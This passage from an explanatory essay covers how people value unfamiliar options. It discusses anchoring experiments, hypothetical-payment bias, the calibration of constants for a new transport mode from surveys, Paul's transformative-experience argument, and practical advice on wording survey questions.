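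*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger experiment that found almost no anchoring effect. The researchers had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, then asked whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price. People who rolled high numbers later wanted an average of €6.07 for the bottle, and those who rolled low numbers wanted €5.79. This 5% difference was not significant, although the experiment had a 99% chance of detecting the effect the researchers had planned for.

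They then pooled 19 studies in which people's answers had real consequences. Anchors had a sizeable effect in studies where people could take the number for a hint about the price, and the effect was larger for unfamiliar goods. The effect was close to zero where people could see that the number was random. In one earlier study, about a third of participants said they had thought even social security digits were informative. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found the effect generally robust in their own replications, but Ioannidis and colleagues note that the participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the number.

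On this reading, people too readily treat a number as information, and the number doesn't directly shape their preferences. The evidence for this is thin for the case that matters most here, because only one of the pooled results combined an unfamiliar good with a plainly random number, and it came from 108 people. Anchors also affect much more than prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, found a large average effect even after allowing for publication bias.

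The disagreement makes little practical difference to a survey designer. If a questionnaire about a new train line mentions a $4 fare, people can reasonably assume that someone chose the figure for a reason rather than at random, and both sides expect an anchor to affect people's answers in those conditions.

### Imagining a food from its ingredients

Neuroscientists used brain imaging to study how people value something new. They showed 19 people foods made from familiar ingredients that they had never tasted together, such as a tea-flavoured jelly and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. Brain cells respond less strongly to the same thing the second time in a row, so a weaker response can indicate that two thoughts use some of the same cells. When participants imagined the tea jelly just after imagining tea, the response in two brain regions involved in memory and valuation was weaker than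 when they had just imagined avocado. This suggests that they valued the jelly by recalling tea and jelly together.

The effect was weaker in a second group of 20 people, who had tasted each food once. It also faded in the first group as they kept imagining the foods without tasting them. So a value may settle through repeated imagining as well as through experience. If so, a person who has answered the same question several times may give steadier answers without having learned anything about the option. The experiment was small and studied how people form these values. It did not measure whether they enjoyed the food as much as they expected.

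Like attribute-based extrapolation, this process can fail when someone likes the parts but not the combination.

### Saying yes and paying

For decades, transport planners have used stated-preference surveys to ask people about services that don't exist. In a typical question, people see the times and costs of a car trip and a trip on a proposed tram, and say which they would choose. Planners can vary fares and times that never varied in real life, so they can use the answers to estimate weights for them that they couldn't estimate from past choices. The weakness is that the person doesn't have to pay the fare or make the trip.

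Experiments that ask the same question with and without real payment measure how much people overstate what they would pay. In a 2001 meta-analysis, John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their valuations by an average factor of about 3 when the payment was hypothetical. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of 1.35, with a few very large ratios that would raise the mean. If people say a tram ride is worth $8, dividing by 1.35 gives $5.93 and dividing by 3 gives $2.67. An analyst therefore can't correct a survey about a new option with a standard discount.

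*Bespoke Mode Choice Models* (2014), the UK Department for Transport's guidance for forecasters, treats records of actual behaviour as inherently more credible than survey answers. But a new mode of transport has no such records, so the guidance calls for a survey. Records based on travellers' reports of their own trips are biased too, because travellers often underestimate the cost of the mode they use and overestimate the cost of the others.

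### Fitting the constant from surveys and real choices

The Department for Transport gives three reasons not to copy a new mode's constant straight from a survey. Respondents chose from a different set of options than travellers will have, their answers may be biased, and the answers may be on the wrong scale. The scale can be wrong because survey answers contain a different amount of noise from real choices. More noise makes every estimated weight smaller and moves the predicted shares closer together, which tends to overstate the share of an option that few people would really choose.

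Analysts deal with scale by fitting one model to both kinds of data. The weights keep the same proportions in both, but a scale factor μ multiplies the utilities in the survey:

real choices: V(i) = a(i) + w₁x₁(i) + w₂x₂(i) + ...

survey answers: V(i) = μ × [a′(i) + w₁x₁(i) + w₂x₂(i) + ...]

Here a(i) is an option's constant in real life and a′(i) is its constant in the survey. Suppose an extra dollar of cost lowers utility by 0.4 in real choices but by 0.2 in the survey, so μ = 0.5. A proposed tram has a constant of −0.3 relative to the car in the survey. Dividing by μ gives −0.6 on the real-life scale.

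The survey also included the existing bus. Its constant was −0.5, or −1.0 after the same correction, but records of real trips give −1.4. People were therefore 0.4 more favourable to the bus in the survey than they are in practice. If they were also 0.4 too favourable to the tram, its constant should be −1.0. The table gives the tram's predicted share against the car when both have the same times and costs.

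| How the analyst sets the tram's constant | Constant | Tram's share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the survey | −0.3 | 43% |
| Corrected for scale | −0.6 | 35% |
| Corrected for scale and for the bias seen with the bus | −1.0 | 27% |

Real choices determine the correction for scale, but the data do not show that people exaggerate equally about a bus they know and a tram they might like to see built. Cherchi and Ortuzar (2006), in *On Fitting Mode Specific Constants in the Presence of New Options*, studied the problem on a corridor near Cagliari in Sardinia and concluded that no practical method suits every purpose. One difficult case is an advanced train that replaces an ordinary one, because the analyst must decide how much of the old train's constant still applies. The Department for Transport also sees no easy solution, and suggests looking at similar situations elsewhere and repeating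 the forecast with different values of the constant.

Differences in choice sets also affect substitution. In *Methodological challenges in modelling the choice of mode*, Flügel, Halse and colleagues examined surveys for a proposed high-speed railway in Norway. Each respondent chose only between the new train and the mode they had used on their last trip. This kept the questions simple, but the answers contain no direct information about how a driver would choose between, say, a plane and a bus.

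The official forecast used the noise in each group's answers to decide which modes were close substitutes. Noisy answers from drivers might mean that cars and fast trains share few unrecorded features and so belong in different nests, or that drivers differ more among themselves than train passengers do. Flügel and colleagues therefore combined the survey with people's real choices among existing modes. They also proposed a cross-nested model, in which an option can belong partly to several nests. The door-to-door minibus, for example, might belong to both the bus nest and the car nest.

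### Experiences that can't be valued in advance

All these methods assume that a wrong answer distorts a value that a better survey could recover. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some options have no such value to recover until the person has experienced them. In the usual account of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome and weights it by its probability. For many choices, that value depends on what the outcome would be like for the person. But some experiences are so unlike a person's earlier ones that the person can't know beforehand what they will be like. Someone who has never tasted a durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, can't assign a value to its taste, and better information about the probabilities would not supply one.

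Other experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. Someone who doesn't want children may become a devoted parent who can't imagine wanting anything else. Even a perfect forecast of the parent's satisfaction wouldn't settle whether the choice should follow the person's current preferences or the ones they would acquire.

Critics reply that other people's reports can supply the missing value. If 90 of 100 similar people were glad they had made a choice, that is evidence about the next person, just as ridership in one city is evidence about ridership in another. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who chose an experience may have been the ones most likely to enjoy it, and if the experience changed their preferences, they are judging it by the new ones. Paul also objects that someone who makes a deeply personal choice based only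 on statistics has set aside their own point of view. That objection matters less to a forecaster, who wants to know how many people will ride the tram.

Paul's own answer is that a person can choose an experience for the sake of discovering what it is like, and who they would become. Discovery can also have an ordinary practical value. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 30% chance that a new service would be worth 10 units a month more than the present one, and a 70% chance that it would be worth 6 less. The average is a loss of 1.2 a month, so a commuter who had to commit for a year should expect to lose 14.4. A commuter who could switch back after the first month would stay only if the service turned out well. The expected gain over the year is then

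−1.2 + 0.3 × 11 × 10 = 31.8

The calculation requires only rough probabilities and values, so a person can do it without knowing what the service feels like. But it assumes that a month's trial is enough to decide and that the person can go back unchanged, which isn't true of becoming a parent.

Another reply is that people can often judge an option by properties they already understand. They know that a shark attack would be bad without having experienced one, because they are familiar with injury and pain. A prospective parent can consider money, sleep and a wish to care for someone. This relies on the earlier idea that preferences rest on properties. It works when the familiar properties settle the choice, but not when the new experience itself is most of what matters, as with the durian.

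Participants in the noise experiments knew exactly what the noise was like and still had no settled price for it. This is a further difficulty, and Paul's argument does not depend on it. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three more studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### How to put the question

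The best-supported advice is to ask for comparisons instead of absolute values. In an experiment with consumer goods, Ariely and colleagues used the last two digits of people's social security numbers as a price. People whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard and those in the bottom fifth offered $16, yet more than 95% of all participants valued the keyboard above a trackball. Comparisons with a familiar option are the most useful because they also help place the new option on the scale of known utilities.

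The vinegar experiment is a reason to keep suggestive numbers out of the questions before the comparison. The order of questions also matters. Students priced the same 300-second noise at $5.56 if they had just priced a shorter one and at $3.65 if they had just priced a longer one. Varying the order between people prevents one sequence from shifting everyone's answers in the same way. If a questionnaire has to mention a price, showing different prices to different people reveals how much their answers depend on it.

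Comparing options side by side can also change which one people prefer. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while those who saw both preferred the second. It seems reasonable to infer that questions should present options as people would see them in the real choice, though this would need testing for each kind of choice. Commuters usually compare a tram with a car, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees a single answer.

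Describing consequences is also reasonable but less well supported. A person asked to approve an AI agent's use of a new tool can judge "this deletes the photos and you can't get them back" more easily than the name of a command. The imaging results fit this advice, since people seem to work out the value of a new option from its familiar parts. But none of these experiments tested whether fuller descriptions make people's answers match their later choices more closely, and people who knew exactly what the noise was like were still influenced by the anchor.

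Letting people try a reversible option has stronger support, mainly because a trial produces real choices. For example, people's reluctance to walk to BART appeared only once the trains were running. What people say after a short sample is weaker evidence, as the noise and *Tom Sawyer* studies show. A planner who runs a trial bus service should therefore give more weight to who keeps riding than to a questionnaire after the first trip.

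Asking again later makes sense if something has happened in between. The Department for Transport warns that people take time to learn about a new service and change their habits, and it expects most of this delay to be over after about two years. Repeating a question within the same session is much less informative. In the noise experiment, the two groups were still giving different prices on the ninth trial, and each group's answers were consistent enough to look like a settled preference.
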